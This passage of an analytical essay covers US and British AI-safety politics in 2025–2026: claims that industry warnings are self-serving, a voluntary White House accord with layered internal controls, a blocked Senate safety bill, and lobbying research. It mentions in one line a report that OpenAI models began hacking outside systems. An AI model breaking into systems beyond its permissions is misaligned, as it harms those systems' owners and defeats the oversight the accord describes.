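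Sacks also had a financial interest in AI policy. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he and his investment firm still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI, some of which could benefit from the policies he was promoting. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. His accusation could still be right despite these stakes, as could Clark's essay despite Clark's stock.

Sacks used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" to extend the accusation from one company to a network of people who warn about AI and their funders. Such a network exists, but it can't explain why some academics outside it also expressed worry in the AI Impacts surveys.

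By September 2026 the president was calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" that helped China. This charge is about who benefits from a slowdown, not who sells AI, so it could be true even if Amodei owned no shares in Anthropic.

That month Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). Taken alone, the remark could imply either that rules must be needed, since even the companies want them, or that the companies' support makes the rules suspect. Vance's record supports the second reading. At a Senate hearing in July 2024 he worried that rules passed under pressure from leading AI companies would help those companies and not consumers. In Paris the following February, he said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether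 it would benefit the public or the incumbent. That question is worth asking of each proposed rule, because the answer will vary.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new term for artificial intelligence, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

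Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and that stop it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls are working and whether someone has fixed the problems they find.
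3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This system is reasonable on paper and resembles how large banks organise their own risk management. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves safety to each company, although it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

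The day's other news showed why a company's own controls may not be enough. While Sam Altman was on stage presenting new products, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The second layer is useful only if executives listen to it. The third and fourth layers are meant to catch them when they don't, but the accord doesn't require companies to hire a critical auditor, and a board committee answers to the same shareholders as the executives.

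Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". According to Basu, Sacks treated it as a finished job and gave Trump the credit. The government was now leaving safety to six companies, including one that Sacks had accused a year earlier of using safety to capture the government.

When a reporter asked why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Only 24% of Americans had at least some trust in tech leaders, and few policies seem to depend on that trust as much as self-regulation does.

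### One objection in the Senate

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to pass a law that would not have depended on trust. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those that posed an imminent threat to national security.

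Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill immediately if nobody objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting.

The failure is weak evidence about how much support the bill had. The Senate normally passes contested bills only after committee work and a vote of 60 senators to end debate, and Warner's bill was so new that it didn't have a number. A senator who wanted strict AI rules might have objected to passing this bill in an afternoon. Senators often ask for unanimous consent to make the other party object in public, and Warner probably didn't expect to succeed. But senators also use the procedure to pass bills. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate that week, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing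 AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Cruz objected that the bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and didn't want Congress to legislate hastily. In Roll Call's account of his objection, he did not accuse the companies of raising false alarms, and he said he shared the concerns about AI safety.

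He was also working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader, but their talks had stalled. That morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two sides hadn't agreed on a text, and that the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame-duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Warner promised to keep pushing his own bill. His co-sponsor Brian Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if a catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise to deal with AI in the lame-duck session.

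### Whether lost credibility stopped the rules

Critics of the companies had been calling the warnings self-serving for three years when, in September 2026, the warnings led to a voluntary accord and a blocked bill. The criticism may have contributed to this outcome, since sceptical legislators might have acted if someone more trustworthy had asked them to.

The timing doesn't strongly support the idea that distrust of industry warnings shaped policy. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. It didn't mention companies faking a danger. Trump repealed the order on his first day in office, nine months before Sacks attacked Anthropic. The day before Amodei published his essay, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split in the Senate talks over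 how far to go, so the reaction to the essay can't have caused the split. The best evidence for the idea is Vance, who was suspicious of incumbents asking for regulation long before he was vice president. His suspicion may be a real part of his reasoning.

The theory can also be tested on AI rules that no frontier company's warning could have discredited. The day after he stopped Warner's bill, Cruz blocked one by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). People can believe deepfakes exist without trusting Amodei. Cruz doesn't oppose every AI law, since he and Klobuchar wrote the 2025 act that makes websites remove intimate deepfakes. But his objections to two bills with such different purposes suggest that he was more worried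 about regulation itself than about who was asking for it.

The accord is even harder to reconcile with the theory, because a government that rejected regulation because it thought AI executives were manipulating it should not want to leave safety to them. Trump's answer about "outstanding people" makes sense if he opposed regulation for other reasons and was willing to trust or distrust the companies, whichever helped his case.

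People with much less to gain, such as Hinton and Bengio, had given similar warnings. If the companies' motives were the main obstacle, those warnings should have had more effect.

The reasons politicians give in public are probably closer to the real ones. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to grow the economy and compete with countries like China. Only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. Republican leaders who prioritize growth and competition with China therefore agree with many of their voters. They agree less with their voters on regulation, since 53% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little.

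Lobbying is another possible cause. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores gave legislators a reason to avoid the subject, and Huang, who thinks no new laws are needed, sat beside Trump when the accord was announced. The effect of such access is hard to measure. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines a more visible channel, the written comments that US agencies invite before they make rules or publish guidance. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited.

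Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This contradicts one theory of regulatory capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers concluded that there was little support for the idea that companies capture regulators this way through public comments alone. But earlier studies they cite found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules, and a company with direct access to the president doesn't need to rely on evidence in public comments.

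Lost credibility may still have mattered at the margin. A politician who opposes safety standards disagrees with 86% of the public. The charge of self-interest lets the politician change the subject to a power grab by AI billionaires, which 74% of the public opposes. That helps someone who has already decided to vote no, and it might sway a colleague who hasn't decided. It seems unlikely, though, that Trump or Cruz would have supported Warner's bill if Anthropic had been a charity.

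### Distrust as a reason for stricter law

Distrust of AI companies can support different policies. Schatz used it to argue for Warner's bill, asking the Senate whether it trusted companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history to regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of those listings instead. Critics who call the warnings advertising express nearly the same suspicion, but Schatz concluded that the standards had to be mandatory.

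Some Republicans agree. In a Washington Post article on the day of the accord, Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Two weeks earlier, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Fight for the Future assumes that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself, which resembles Sacks's criticism of Anthropic. But the group wants Congress to hold companies accountable for past harm as well as prevent future harm. Accountability for past harm would be an odd goal for a rule designed by the industry. A company seeking regulatory capture might welcome a costly test that its competitors can't afford, but it would gain much less from paying for its own past mistakes.

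Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, reached a similar position through competition law. In a May 2023 essay in the New York Times, she argued that the government had let an earlier generation of internet companies become too powerful before it understood what they were doing, and that it shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. She feared that a few companies controlled the computing power and data that everyone else needed. In January 2024 the commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships.

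Khan and Sacks both worry that large AI companies will use their position to shut out smaller ones. Sacks wants fewer rules, while Khan wanted to enforce existing laws against fraud, collusion and discrimination. Those laws already apply to AI companies, so enforcing them wouldn't create a new licence for incumbents to exploit. Khan could hold this position without thinking the warnings were fake. Later in 2023, she told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that she was an optimist and put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 15%.

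Whether distrust leads to Sacks's position or Khan's seems to depend on what a person thinks of government. Someone who expects regulators to end up serving the industry will see a new agency as another advantage for Anthropic, while someone who thinks regulators can resist will see it as the only thing that might stop the company. Evidence about how particular agencies have behaved might settle this disagreement, but evidence about AI executives' sincerity can't.

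The British government has been much more willing than Trump's to accept the warnings. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact, covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

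These proposals go further than the White House accord because governments, not just companies, would agree to them, but they are not yet binding either. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. His reason is that a country that acts alone may lose business to one that doesn't, which is similar to the reason companies give for not slowing down alone and to Cruz's worry about China. Although Burnham believes the warning and wants independent checks, British AI companies still have no new law to obey.
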